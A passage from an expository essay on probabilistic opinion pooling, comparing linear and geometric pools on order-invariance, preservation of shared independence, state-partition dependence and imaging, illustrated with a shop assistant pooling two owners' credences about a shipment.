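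A group of two people can't avoid the inconsistency by treating some states specially, as the assistant did when it doubled the credence in "lost". Russell and colleagues show in Fact 3 that the other three conditions are inconsistent even without neutrality. When both people think one state at least as probable as another, those conditions require the group's ratio between the two states to be the average of the two people's ratios. Suppose the owners' credences were (1/5, 1/5, 3/5) and (1/7, 3/7, 3/7). Their ratios of late to on time are 1 and 3, which average 2, and their ratios of lost to late are 3 and 1, which also average 2. The group must then think lost four times as probable as on time, although both owners think it three times as probable.

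So if the shop's assistant treats its two owners equally and conditions on events, it must sometimes overrule them when they agree. Suppose an insurer sells a ticket for £35 that pays £100 if the shipment is late. Each owner thinks the ticket is worth £30 and would refuse it. An assistant with a credence of 0.380 values it at £38 and buys it on their behalf.

There are two arguments for overruling agreement, even though it looks bad. The first is that this is how the geometric pool protects Acme's board from its sure loss. The pool gives a probability of 1/2 to exactly one factory succeeding, although every director gives it 5/9, so the board refuses the stockbroker's opening bet.

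The other is that people can agree on the probability of a compound event for different reasons, as Dietrich and List (2017) point out in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. The owners both give 0.7 to the shipment not being late, but owner 1 mostly expects it on time and owner 2 mostly expects it to be lost. If the carrier rules out loss, their shared credence of 0.3 in "late" becomes 0.33 for owner 1 and 0.75 for owner 2.

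The geometric pool does preserve a more durable kind of agreement, about the ratio of two states' probabilities. If both owners give the same ratio, so does the group, and no shared evidence can make the owners disagree about it later. This is arguably the agreement that matters if the group's opinion should hold up as evidence arrives. But it does less to explain to the owners why their assistant bought a ticket that neither of them wanted.

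### The dispute over dividing the states

The dependence on how the states are divided has drawn sharper criticism. Alex Mennen's post *average probabilities not log odds* describes three experts asked about an event A. One says 50%, the other two say 25%, and the geometric pool gives 32.5%. It then turns out that exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling each event separately gives all three 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to less than 100%.

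A commenter replied that the group can just rescale the probabilities, which gives each event 1/3. Mennen objects that A's probability then depends on which other questions somebody asked. The experts' disagreement about B and C can't count as evidence for A either, because asking about B and C can raise the pooled probability of A but never lower it, whatever the experts say. Evidence that could raise a probability must also be able to lower it.

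The shop could lose money through this. Suppose the assistant has asked only about on-time delivery and will trade at its current credence. A bookmaker gives it £28.99 for a ticket that pays £100 if the shipment is on time. The bookmaker then gets the assistant to ask the owners about late delivery and loss separately, and sells the ticket back for £31.01. Nobody has learned anything about the shipment, and the bookmaker could not have lost money whatever the owners had said.

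The post *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* replies that the fault lies in merging the states, because a merged state has no fixed likelihood. The scan has a probability of 0.4 if the shipment will be late and 0.2 if it will be lost. Its probability given "not on time" is somewhere in between, and where it falls depends on how probable one thinks each of the two is:

L(not on time) = [C(late) × 0.4 + C(lost) × 0.2] / [C(late) + C(lost)].

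This is 0.35 for owner 1 and 0.267 for owner 2. The owners agreed on the scan's likelihoods when there were three states, but with two states owner 1 thinks the scan favours on time by 2.3 to 1, and owner 2 thinks it does so by 3 to 1. Order-invariance is guaranteed only for evidence with a shared likelihood, so it is no longer guaranteed here. Updating first gives a probability of 0.517 for on time. Pooling first gives 0.483 with owner 1's figure and 0.551 with owner 2's, and 0.551 is just high enough for the assistant to promise delivery.

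This is a good reason not to merge states that the evidence treats differently, but it doesn't determine which list of states is right, a question *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* leaves open. The post considers allowing a merger only if the evidence is equally probable under each of the merged states, but rejects this as too strict because one can always split a state by whether the evidence occurs.

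In the comments there, Mennen considers whether the geometric pool implicitly assumes that all the listed states start out equally probable, so that A starts at 1/2 on one list and 1/3 on the other. He rejects this because pooling opinions about a continuous quantity gives compatible results even after its scale is stretched, which would change what "equally probable" means. He attributes the difference to the experts' disagreement about what will happen if A doesn't, which the longer list includes and the shorter one omits. The same is true in the shop, and a group that uses the geometric pool has to decide which disagreements to leave out.

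### Steering the result by adding a question

Whoever makes that decision can influence what the group does. Suppose someone proposes splitting "late" by its cause, a storm or a strike. Owner 1 divides the 0.3 into 0.29 for a storm and 0.01 for a strike, and owner 2 does the reverse. The scan is equally probable under both causes, so the owners still share a likelihood. Merging the two causes would also pass the test for harmless mergers. But the geometric averages of the owners' probabilities for the two kinds of lateness add up to 0.108 instead of 0.3.

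| States on the list | On time before the scan | On time after the scan | Promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, not on time | 0.290 | 0.517 (updating first) | No |
| On time, late, lost | 0.310 | 0.537 | No |
| On time, late (storm), late (strike), lost | 0.410 | 0.680 | Yes |

The customer doesn't care why a parcel is late, and neither owner has changed their mind about whether it will be. Yet adding the question of why changes the group's decision from refusing the promise to making it. Splitting the states outside an event in a way that brings out the owners' disagreement raises the group's credence in the event, while splitting the event itself in that way lowers it. Splitting the states by a coin toss would change nothing, because the owners agree about the coin.

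Dietrich and List count protection against this as an advantage of event-by-event pooling. If a group pools this way, nobody can change its credence in snow by adding hail to the list. But the only order-invariant rules with this protection are dictatorships, so a group has to choose which kind of manipulation to risk. Anyone who controls when evidence arrives can manipulate the linear pool, and anyone who controls the list of states can manipulate the geometric pool. The list is easier to guard, because the owners can fix it before anyone states a credence, but they can't tell the carrier when to send its scans. They would still have to reopen the list if customs unexpectedly seized the shipment.

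A natural list of events to start from would help. Dietrich and List distinguish basic events, such as rain, from compounds, such as "rain or heat", and argue that only the basic ones need event-by-event pooling. They admit that no purely formal test separates the two, and suggest asking whether ordinary language expresses the event in a simple sentence. "The shipment will be on time" is such a sentence, so the geometric pool's shifting answers can't be excused by calling the event artificial. Even if the requirement covers only basic events, the group may not avoid linear pooling. If those events have certain logical connections and the group preserves consensus on them, Dietrich and List's theorems still require a weighted average for each basic event, with the same weights for all of them.

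### Giving up something else instead

Facts 1 and 2 assume that the members' current credences determine the group's. A group that averages its members' priors once and then only updates that average drops this assumption and keeps both attractive properties. Evidence changes the members' weights, but at any given time the same weights apply to every event, so if all members assign an event the same probability, the group does too. Merging "late" and "lost" doesn't change the weights, so the shop's assistant reaches 0.596 for "on time" with either list.

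The theorems also assume that the group has a single credence function. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that a group of Bayesians doesn't always need one. The shop could, for instance, keep every weighted average of the owners' credences. Updating changes the weights in each average, but the collection already includes every possible set of weights, so it comes out the same whether the shop pools or updates first. On Monday, all the averages give "late" 0.3, and their credences in "on time" range from 0.1 to 0.6 whether or not late and lost are merged. After the scan, the range for "on time" is 0.25 to 0.774. This range includes the 0.55 threshold, so the assistant would need another rule to decide whether to make the promise.

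## Can the pool also keep what everyone agrees is independent?

Two events, E and F, are independent for a person if learning about one would not change that person's credence in the other. In symbols, C(E and F) = C(E) × C(F). The shop's owners could disagree about how likely fog is at the port next week and how likely the carrier's drivers are to strike, but still agree that the two are independent. If the assistant pools their credences linearly, the result usually won't treat fog and strikes as independent, even though every owner does.

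*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman 2013, first published in 1999) gives an example with two agents and two events. With the owners as the agents and fog and a strike as the events, owner 1 gives each event a credence of 0.5, and owner 2 gives fog 0.8 and a strike 0.6. Each owner multiplies these figures to get credences in the four combinations. Both pools in the table use equal weights.

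| | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and strike | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.367 |
| Fog only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.300 |
| Strike only | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.150 |
| Fog, given a strike | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.667 |
| Fog, given no strike | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.633 | 0.667 |

(Pennock and Wellman print 0.41 for the linear pool's credence in fog only, but the average of 0.25 and 0.32 is 0.285.)

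The linear pool starts with a credence of 0.65 in fog, and news of a strike raises it to 0.664. The strike shifts weight towards owner 2, who thought it more likely and who also happens to expect fog. This is the gap between the two orders again, because the news changes neither owner's opinion about fog, and updating first would leave the average at 0.65. For two principals who both hold E and F to be independent, the earlier formula for that gap gives the size of the error in the group's credence in both events:

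G(E and F) − G(E) × G(F) = w₁w₂ × [C₁(E) − C₂(E)] × [C₁(F) − C₂(F)].

Here that is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0075. The product is zero only if one principal has all the weight or the two agree on the probability of one of the events.

### What the group loses

Independence makes large models manageable. Thirty yes-or-no events have more than a billion combinations, and without any independence a person needs a credence in each. In a *Bayesian network*, arrows run to each event from its parents, the events it directly depends on, and the network stores only the event's probability for each combination of its parents' outcomes. If no event has more than three parents, thirty events need at most 240 numbers. According to Pennock and Wellman, a network for the linear pool would in general need a link between every pair of events, even if every member's own network has few links. An assistant could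 avoid this by storing the owners' networks separately and averaging their answers to each question.

People who agree that two events are independent agree that neither is evidence about the other. Averaging can also reverse a shared judgment that one event is evidence against another. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, consider two equally competent people who learn that they disagree. One gives credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to "p and q", "p only", "q only" and "neither", and the other gives 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Both treat p as evidence against q. Learning p would lower the first person's credence in q from 0.4 to 0.333 and the second's from 0.7 to 0.688. But if they average their credences, learning p raises the credence in q from 0.55 to 0.591. Geometric pooling avoids this reversal. With only two events, the pool's odds ratio, which measures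 how strongly the events go together, is a geometric average of the members' odds ratios, so it is below 1 when theirs are.

Jehle and Fitelson also worry about decisions that depend on causal structure. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the chooser would take just that box and leave a second, smaller prize. The usual Bayesian argument for taking both assumes that, given the right causal hypothesis, the money is independent of the choice. If pooling destroyed this independence, a person could switch to taking one box merely because they and a peer disagreed about some probabilities, even though they agreed about the causes throughout.

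Losing the agreed independence can also cost money. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler describe two meteorologists whose credences in rain tomorrow are 0.40 and 0.55. Their credences that a biased coin will land heads are 0.2 and 0.6, and both think the coin is irrelevant to the weather. Averaging their credences in "heads and rain" gives 0.205, but multiplying their average credences in heads and in rain gives 0.19. If they use the average for some bets and treat the events as independent for others, a gambler can exploit them. Elkin and Wheeler use four tickets, but one is enough. The gambler buys a €100 ticket on heads and rain from them for €19 and sells it back for €20.50.

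The meteorologists can avoid this by always using the average, but then they would pay to see the coin. Suppose somebody offers them a ticket for €50 that pays €100 if it rains. Their average credence in rain is 0.475, so they would refuse. If they saw the coin land heads, their average would rise to 0.5125 and they would buy the ticket, expecting to gain €1.25. Since they give heads a credence of 0.4, seeing the result is worth 50 cents to them. Elkin and Wheeler call this absurd, because each meteorologist thinks the toss is independent of rain.

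A linear pool has the credences of someone who thinks that one member is right about everything but isn't sure which. To that person, heads is evidence that the second meteorologist is right, and so evidence for rain. That inference is reasonable if skill with coins goes along with skill at forecasting, but not if the weights reflect shares of a business.

### From Laddaga's objection to a general theorem

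In 1977, Robert Laddaga objected that weighted averaging, which the philosopher Keith Lehrer had proposed as a route to consensus, can lose independence that everyone agrees on. Lehrer and Wagner replied in 1983 with results which imply, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana explain, that only dictatorships both pool one event at a time and preserve every shared independence. But Lehrer and Wagner did not conclude that people should stop averaging. They thought the violations were of "negligible epistemic significance" (quoted in Elkin and Wheeler).

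The geometric pool doesn't pool one event at a time, so it might have seemed a way out. In 1987 Genest and Wagner closed it off with a theorem that covers both kinds of pool, which Pennock and Wellman report. It assumes that:

- There are at least five states.
- The rule treats each state separately and in the same way, as in Genest's theorem of 1984. The group's odds between two states therefore depend only on the members' credences in those two.
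- The rule works for every profile, and any two events that all the members hold to be independent stay independent in the pool.

Only dictatorships meet these conditions. None of the conditions involves learning or the order of pooling and learning, and the theorem holds without the assumption that the group adopts an opinion all its members share.

The main step of the proof takes two events, E and F, and puts one state in each of "both", "E only" and "F only". The remaining two states go in "neither". Let a, b and c be the lists of the members' credences in the first three states, and x and y the lists for the last two. A member i holds E and F to be independent if aᵢ × (xᵢ + yᵢ) = bᵢ × cᵢ. If g is the function that the rule applies to each state, the group must therefore satisfy

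g(a) × [g(x) + g(y)] = g(b) × g(c).

The members can move credence between the two "neither" states without changing the total. E and F are still independent for each member, and a, b and c stay the same. So g(x) + g(y) must also stay the same, which means it depends only on x + y. This gives Cauchy's equation again, and since g can't be negative, g must be a weighted sum of the members' credences, possibly plus a constant. The constant must be zero, because otherwise the rule would create dependence even among members with identical credences. Only the linear pools remain, and the formula for their error shows that they fail unless one member has all the weight.

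With four states, each of the four combinations contains exactly one state, so no credence can move between states within a combination. Independence then requires only that the credences in "both" and "neither" have the same product as the credences in "E only" and "F only". Raising credences to powers and multiplying them preserves this equality, so the geometric pool passes the test in the table, and the multiplicative pool would too. With a fifth state, independence involves a sum, which the geometric pool doesn't preserve.

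### Independence and order are separate demands

Elkin and Pettigrew list order-invariance and independence preservation as separate criteria, and a rule can meet either one without the other. The geometric pool is order-invariant but loses some independences that all the principals agree on when there are five or more states.

The opposite case arises if the earlier rule, which favoured whichever owner had the highest credence in any single state, gives that owner all the weight, with ties going to owner 2. The pool is then always one owner's credence function, so it keeps every independence the owners share. But the order of pooling and updating still matters. After the scan, pooling first gives "on time" a credence of 0.25, while updating first gives it 0.774.

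The same change to the rule that depends on disagreement meets both demands, at least for evidence like the scan. The assistant would follow owner 1 alone when the owners disagree drastically, and owner 2 alone otherwise. This rule ignores one owner completely on every occasion, though it isn't strictly a dictatorship, and a tiny change in the owners' credences can change which owner it ignores.

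The clash comes from treating each state separately. Under that condition, order-invariance leaves the geometric pools, and independence preservation leaves only dictatorships.

A group that keeps every weighted average of its members' credences, instead of choosing one, can have a version of both properties. The shop's credences in fog range from 0.5 to 0.8 both before and after news of a strike. Stewart and Ojea Quintana call this preserving irrelevance. Most of the averages still treat fog and strikes as dependent, so the news changes their credences in fog, but the range across all of them stays the same.

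### Two causes of one effect

The geometric pool's failure occurs in a common kind of problem. Suppose the assistant adds a third event, a late delivery, which either fog or a strike can cause. The owners agree about how likely a late delivery is if there is only fog, only a strike, or neither. If both happen, owner 1 puts the chance at 0.9, while owner 2 puts it at 0.1 because they expect the carrier to switch to rail. Their credences in fog and strikes are the same as in the table, and each still considers the two independent.

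The equal-weight geometric pool of the eight combinations now gives fog a credence of 0.545 if there is a strike and 0.667 if there isn't. If there is both fog and a strike, one owner gives a late delivery a credence of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The geometric average is 0.3 for a late delivery and also 0.3 for one that isn't late. These add up to 0.6, so fog with a strike loses 40% of its weight before rescaling. The other cases lose nothing, because the owners agree about what would happen in them. The disagreement about late deliveries therefore makes the pool treat fog and strikes as tending not to occur together, which neither owner believes.

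Pennock and Wellman prove that the geometric pool preserves an important class of independences, called Markov independences. An event A is Markov independent of a set of events X, given another set W, if A is independent of X once the truth about W is known, and A, W and X together include every event on the list. A person's credence in each full combination is then the product of a factor involving only A and W and a factor involving only W and X. The geometric pool multiplies powers of people's credences, so if everyone's credences factor this way, the pool's do too.

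The independence of fog and strikes leaves out the late delivery, so it isn't of this kind. To compare fog with strikes, the group has to add the pooled probabilities for late and not late, and this addition breaks the independence. By contrast, suppose fog can delay both a lorry and a ferry, and both owners think the two delays are independent once they know whether there is fog. That statement mentions all three events, so the geometric pool preserves it.

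This also limits how far someone can steer a geometric pool by adding a question, because a new question can change the pooled credences on the old ones only if the owners think it is connected with them. If both owners think next month's exchange rate is independent of everything else on the list, adding a question about it changes none of their pooled credences about deliveries.

### Combining whole networks

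Markov independences can be drawn as a *Markov network*, which joins events with plain links instead of arrows. Each event is independent of all the others once its neighbours are known. To draw a network for the geometric pool, the assistant only has to include every link that appears in at least one owner's network. If the owners have Bayesian networks, Pennock and Wellman first link any two parents of the same event and drop the arrowheads. This would link fog and strikes, which allows for the dependence that pooling creates.

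The combined network can be much larger than the owners' networks, even if those all have the same arrows. In *Graphical Models for Groups* (2005), Pennock and Wellman add that answering questions from either a linear or a geometric pool is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But using a combined network with few links can still take much less work than listing every state.

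Pennock and Wellman show that no pooling rule can preserve the Bayesian networks themselves if it treats each state separately, respects complete agreement and isn't a dictatorship. This result is stronger than the 1987 theorem in one respect, because it requires the rule to preserve only independences between the listed events, such as fog and strikes, and not between odd compounds of them. The proof is much the same. With three events there are eight states, and the members can move credence between "late" and "not late" within "neither fog nor strike". Respect for agreement has to be an extra assumption here, because a rule that ignored everyone and gave all eight states the same credence would keep the listed events independent. *Graphical Models for Groups* states the result for every pooling rule, but the rules that switch from one owner to the other show that it holds only for rules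 that treat each state separately.

Pooling each entry of the networks separately keeps all the arrows, but Pennock and Wellman show that the result can depend on which way the arrows are drawn. In their example, one agent gives A₁ a credence of 0.2, and gives A₂ 0.4 if A₁ is true and 0.6 if it is false. The other agent's figures are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Averaging each entry gives the group a credence of 0.525 in A₂. If the agents had the same beliefs but drew the arrow from A₂ to A₁, their entries for A₂ would be 0.56 and 0.70, which average 0.63.

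### Pooling along an agreed causal order

This objection is much weaker if everyone agrees on the direction of the arrows. Faria and Smith assume such agreement. Their groups draw a *chain graph*, which sorts the variables into blocks, with arrows from earlier blocks to later ones and plain links between variables within a block. The group then pools the probabilities for each block given its parents, using a geometric pool whose weights sum to one. Faria and Smith require each of these conditional pools to be order-invariant, rather than the pool of credences in whole states, and call this conditional external Bayesianity.

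They also restrict the evidence to data that divide into pieces, each bearing directly on only one block and its parents. Such data can't create connections missing from the agreed graph, as long as any two parents of the same block are already linked.

Suppose the graph has a single arrow, from fog to a late delivery. The owners' credences in fog are 0.5 and 0.8, as before. Owner 1 thinks a delivery has a 0.9 chance of being late in fog, and owner 2 thinks it has a 0.1 chance. Without fog, both say 0.2. With equal weights, the group's credence in fog is 0.667, and the group's chance of a late delivery is 0.5 in fog and 0.2 otherwise. Then a delivery arrives late.

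| How the shop learns from the late delivery | Owner 1's odds of fog | Owner 2's odds of fog | Group's credence in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pools first, then updates | 1 | 4 | 0.833 |
| Each owner updates with their own chances, then it pools | 4.5 | 2 | 0.750 |
| Each owner updates with the group's chances, then it pools | 2.5 | 10 | 0.833 |

The second row differs because the owners don't share a likelihood for fog. Faria and Smith avoid this problem by working backwards from effects to causes. The group pools the chances of a late delivery first, and both owners then use the pooled chances, 0.5 and 0.2, as their shared likelihood for fog. Faria and Smith prove that the two orders then give the same result if the weights for each block depend only on its parents. However, both owners have to reason from a figure of 0.5 that neither believes. Faria and Smith also note that the pool is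 order-invariant in the strict sense only when the graph has no connections between blocks.

The method doesn't preserve the independence of fog and strikes when both can cause a late delivery, because the graph has no link between these two parents. Faria and Smith would add a link and give up the independence, since they expect the evidence to break it anyway. Once a delivery is late, each owner will usually think fog less likely after hearing of a strike, because the strike already explains the delay. A group that expects only separate evidence about fog and strikes, such as weather forecasts and union announcements, can leave late deliveries out of the graph and keep the two independent. Faria and Smith think it would be perverse for such a group to adopt a pool with connections that its members will never believe in.

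### Accidental independence

Keeping some shared independences is much easier than keeping all of them. *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner 2009) proposes that a group look for a pool that suits its members' actual credences, instead of a rule for every possible profile, and preserve only independence that is "epistemically significant". In the version published in 2011, Wagner shows that a group can keep any fixed, finite list of variables independent in this way. For fog and strikes, the assistant could average the owners' credences in each and multiply the averages, which gives a probability of 0.65 × 0.55, or about 0.358, that both occur.

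A die shows why a group might not care about the rest. If owner 1 thinks a die is fair, "even" and "at most two" are independent for owner 1, because only the number two satisfies both, and 1/6 = 1/2 × 1/3. Suppose owner 2 thinks the die is loaded, with credences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4 in the numbers one to six. The events are also independent for owner 2, since 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.4. Neither the linear nor the geometric pool keeps them independent. For example, the equal-weight geometric pool gives "even" 0.621, which rises to 0.634 if the number is at most two. But the owners agreed only by coincidence. If owner 2 had thought the die slightly more or less loaded, the events would not have been independent for owner 2.

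The owners, by contrast, think fog and strikes are unconnected because of what they believe about causes, so they could change their minds about how likely either is and still think so. The arguments about Newcomb's problem and paying to see a coin concern this kind of independence, so they give the assistant no reason to preserve independence that is only a numerical coincidence, as with the die.

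Even so, the lack of a causal connection isn't always enough reason for the pool to preserve independence. Suppose owner 1 is certain that each of the carrier's deliveries has a 0.6 chance of being on time, whatever happened to the others, and owner 2 is certain that the chance is 0.1. Each owner then treats the deliveries as independent, and no delivery causes another. If the pool also kept them independent, the carrier's record could never change its forecast for later deliveries. The equal-weight geometric pool gives each delivery a 0.290 chance of being on time, and would give the next one the same chance even after six of the first ten had arrived on time. An assistant that had averaged the owners' priors and then updated would give the next delivery a 0.600 chance, because that record is about 1,800 times as probable on owner 1's view as on owner 2's.

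The owners agree that the deliveries are independent given the carrier's true rate. The assistant can add the rate to its variables and ask each owner how likely 0.6 and 0.1 are. This works if each owner gives the other's figure some credence. The agreed independence is then a Markov independence, so the geometric pool preserves it and can still learn the rate from the record.

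## Should the two orders be required to agree at all?

A group that wants order-invariance must either accept a dictator or let its list of states affect its answers. If it also treats its members alike and the states alike, it must sometimes overrule an opinion all its members share. Yang doubts that order-invariance justifies these concessions, because people's earlier credences can contain information that their later ones lack.

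In Yang's outbreak example, Alice thought an outbreak unlikely and Bob was certain of a severe one, so news of an outbreak reduces Alice's influence on a linear pool, but only if the pooling comes first. The geometric pool is undefined here because no state gets credence from both experts, but a small change to the numbers makes it defined. Suppose Alice's credences in no outbreak, a mild one and a severe one are (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), and Bob's are (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). After news of an outbreak, the equal-weight geometric pool gives "severe" 0.767 in either order. If Alice had instead expected an outbreak, with credences of (0.01, 0.891, 0.099), the geometric pool would still give 0.767, while the linear pool, updated after pooling, would give 0.545 rather than 0.908. Every order-invariant rule ignores whether Alice expected the outbreak, because its pool-first answer has to match its update-first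 answer, which depends only on the posteriors, and hers are the same in both cases.

Yang's other example concerns a diagnostic test. Alice and Bob disagree about whether a patient is healthy, but both think the test is equally likely to come out good or bad. It comes out good, and their credences that the patient is healthy become 0.9 and 0.8. If it had come out bad, their credences would have been 0.5 and 0, so both experts treat the result as good news. But the same posteriors fit other priors. Both experts might have been certain the patient was healthy after a bad result, in which case the "good" result was bad news. Or Alice might have said 0.9 whatever the test showed, which would raise doubts about whether she understood it. Somebody who hears only 0.9 and 0.8 can't rule these possibilities out, and Yang thinks they could reasonably be more cautious than somebody who knew the priors.

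Both examples count against updating first, and neither gives someone who consults experts a reason to distrust pooling first. Both examples also depend on the earlier credences being lost. The shop's assistant could recover Monday's credences by dividing Tuesday's by the scan's likelihood. It would lose information only if it had no copy of the scan, or if the evidence had ruled out some states, as the news of an outbreak does.

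### What unanimity rules out

Yang also proves that the requirement conflicts with two conditions about unanimity. Both assume that everyone values outcomes on the same scale.

- **Pareto:** if every member expects one action to do at least as well as another, the group ranks it at least as high.
- **Monotonicity:** if the members' credences change so that nobody expects less from an action than before, the group doesn't value it less than before.

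With at least four states, only dictatorships satisfy both conditions and give the same result in either order. The theorem only requires the group to rank all actions consistently and without sudden jumps. The group doesn't need a single credence function, so the theorem also covers groups that are wary of uncertainty.

Together, the two conditions imply that the group's value for an action depends only on the members' expected values for that action. For a bet on one event, this means pooling one event at a time, which conflicts with order-invariance, as noted earlier.

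The theorem does not apply to the geometric pool, which violates both conditions. It violates Pareto when the shop's assistant pays £35 for the insurer's ticket on late delivery, which both owners think is worth £30. It violates monotonicity if both owners then change their credences to (0.345, 0.31, 0.345). Each owner's credence in "late" rises from 0.3 to 0.31, but the pool's falls from 0.380 to 0.31.

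Yang admits that the unanimity conditions can fail too. Suppose a bet pays 1 in either of two states and loses 2 in a third. The bet looks safe if every expert is certain of the first state. If half are certain of the first state and half of the second, they all still value the bet at 1, but a decision maker might conclude from their disagreement that the panel is unreliable and refuse the bet.

Doubts about a panel may be a reason to reject Pareto, but they are no reason to pool geometrically. If one expert's credences are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the other's are (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the geometric pool raises the probability of the third state from 0.01 to 0.048. It would raise that probability just as much if the third state were the one in which the bet paid best.

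### Agreement when nobody was more surprised

Yang's first replacement for order-invariance is *Moderate Commutativity*, which requires the orders to agree only when all the members gave the evidence the same probability. We then can't tell from the evidence who is the better forecaster, so the outbreak example no longer applies. Only the linear pools satisfy this condition, Pareto and monotonicity together.

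To see why, suppose everyone gives event E the probability α. Each member's expected value for an action is α times its value if E happens plus 1 − α times its value if E doesn't. Let a be the list of the members' values given E, let b be the list given not-E, and let I be the function that turns such a list into the group's value. If the orders agree, then

I(αa + (1 − α)b) = αI(a) + (1 − α)I(b).

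When E and its complement each contain at least two states, a and b can be almost any lists, so the equation forces I to be a weighted average.

This doesn't help with the diagnostic test. Both experts gave the good result a probability of 0.5, so the equal-weight linear pool gives good health a probability of 0.85 in either order, whatever they would have said after a bad result. Yang therefore weakens the condition again, so that it applies only if the evidence also rules out exactly one state. With only one state ruled out, no member can have an unusual opinion about the relative probabilities of the ruled-out states. The weaker condition allows cautious rules, which consider a range of weights for the members and value each action at the weights that make it look worst. It also allows a panel of three to use the median of its members' expected values.

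Even this condition rules out some reasonable doubts. If two experts both gave the evidence a probability of 0.1, a decision maker might trust neither of them. But the condition requires the same answer as if both had been certain of the evidence, as long as each expert's posterior is the same in both cases. Yang thinks this matters less when the panel as a whole is known to be competent.

### Whoever schedules the pooling

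The main practical argument for order-invariance is that, without it, whoever schedules the pooling can choose the result. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, who credit the point to Raiffa and to Dietrich and List, explain that someone can give certain opinions more influence by disclosing information at the right moment. Suppose the shop will receive two favourable scans, and someone can decide when the assistant takes its equal-weight average, which it then updates on any remaining scans.

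| When the assistant averages | On time, after both scans |
|---|---|
| Before either scan | 0.783 |
| Between the scans | 0.726 |
| After both scans | 0.676 |

If a broken promise cost the shop £21, making the threshold 0.7, the assistant would promise delivery on either of the first two schedules and decline on the third. Whoever sees the scans first is best placed to exploit this. An owner who trusts the carrier and has just read a favourable scan could ask the assistant to "settle the average" before forwarding the scan.

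The trick works only if someone is free to choose when to average the owners' credences. If the assistant always averages their current credences when a decision is due, the result depends on which scans have arrived by then, but not on when they arrived. The timing of the scans also doesn't matter if the assistant averages the credences once, when it is hired, and only updates that average afterwards. A group can stop this manipulation by fixing its procedure in advance, even if the procedure isn't order-invariant. However, averaging at each decision still exposes the group to a sure loss, and averaging once still requires somebody to choose the starting date.

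Order-invariance also does not remove every advantage of controlling the timetable. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that under geometric pooling, the order in which someone consults their peers can still matter. In their example of the two newspaper columns, a reader who pools geometrically with equal weights gives the second candidate a probability of 0.596 if they read that candidate's column last and 0.636 if they read it first. An editor could exploit this difference by choosing the order of the columns.

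Another argument for requiring agreement doesn't involve manipulation. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, considers experts whose credences in a claim and in its denial don't sum to one. Someone who wants a single coherent opinion from them can correct each expert's credences and then merge them, or merge first and then correct the result, and the two answers can differ. If they do, and nothing favours one procedure over the other, that person can't justify acting on either answer. Pettigrew calls this a "no dilemmas" argument and notes that it fails if there is a principled reason to prefer one procedure.

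Yang's examples give a reason to pool before learning when the members are advisers, because that order makes use of their track records. The reason is much weaker when the members are principals, whose weights may have nothing to do with forecasting skill, so the dilemma remains for them.

### Changing how people update

Leitgeb, in *Imaging all the People*, keeps averaging with fixed weights and replaces conditioning instead. The replacement, *imaging*, comes from David Lewis's work on conditionals. Instead of scaling up all the remaining states in proportion, someone who images on an event moves the probability of each state that it rules out to whichever remaining state is most similar. In the general version, the probability of a state can be split among several others:

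new C(s) = sum over all states t of C(t) × T(t, s).

Here T(t, s) is the fraction of t's probability that moves to s when this evidence arrives.

In Leitgeb's example, two people wonder what is in a fruit basket.

| | Apple and banana | Pear only | Apple only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Person 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Equal-weight average | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

They then hear that there is no banana in the basket. If the message comes from a reliable observer who has touched nothing, they should condition on it. Updating first then gives the group a credence of 0.35 that there is an apple, and pooling first gives 1/3. But suppose the message comes from someone who would have eaten any banana they found. The first state would then have turned into the third, so the first state's probability should move to the third. The two people's credences that there is an apple stay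 at 1/3 and 2/3, and the group's credence is 1/2 whether they update or pool first.

The orders agree because T is the same for everybody. T makes each new credence a fixed weighted sum of old ones, so averaging before or after applying it gives the same result. Conditioning, by contrast, divides each person's credences by the probability they gave to the evidence, which differs from person to person.

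Leitgeb uses a 1982 theorem by Peter Gärdenfors to show that imaging is the only kind of update that commutes with averaging for all weights. Any credence function is a weighted average of certainties, each in a single state, so an update that commutes with averaging is determined by how it changes each of these certainties. Conditioning is undefined for a person who was certain of a state that the evidence rules out, while imaging moves that person's certainty to another state.

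Leitgeb recommends imaging only for news that the world has changed, and imaging gives poor results for other news. If nobody touched the basket, the absence of a banana is no evidence for "apple only" over "pear only". Person 1 thought "pear only" four times as probable as "apple only" and should still think so, but imaging would reduce this to twice as probable. The tracking scan also gives information about a shipment already on its way, so imaging can't replace Bayes' rule there.

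The members must also agree about how the change works. Suppose the carrier announces that it has recovered every lost parcel. If owner 1 assumes recovered parcels go by plane and owner 2 assumes they wait for the next ship, they have no shared T.

With imaging, a linear pool therefore gives the same result before or after learning only if all the evidence reports changes whose effects everyone agrees on. Most groups will also make discoveries, and for those the order still matters. Whoever words the message also gains some influence, because listeners should update differently on "there is no banana" depending on whether they think somebody removed it.

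Switching to the geometric pool restores agreement under conditioning but loses it under imaging. If both owners agree that recovered parcels will arrive late, imaging on the announcement moves all the probability of "lost" to "late". The equal-weight geometric pool then gives "on time" a probability of 0.290 if the owners update first and 0.310 if the assistant pools first. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that, apart from dictatorships, no rule that returns a single credence function commutes with both conditioning and imaging.

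### Keeping every average

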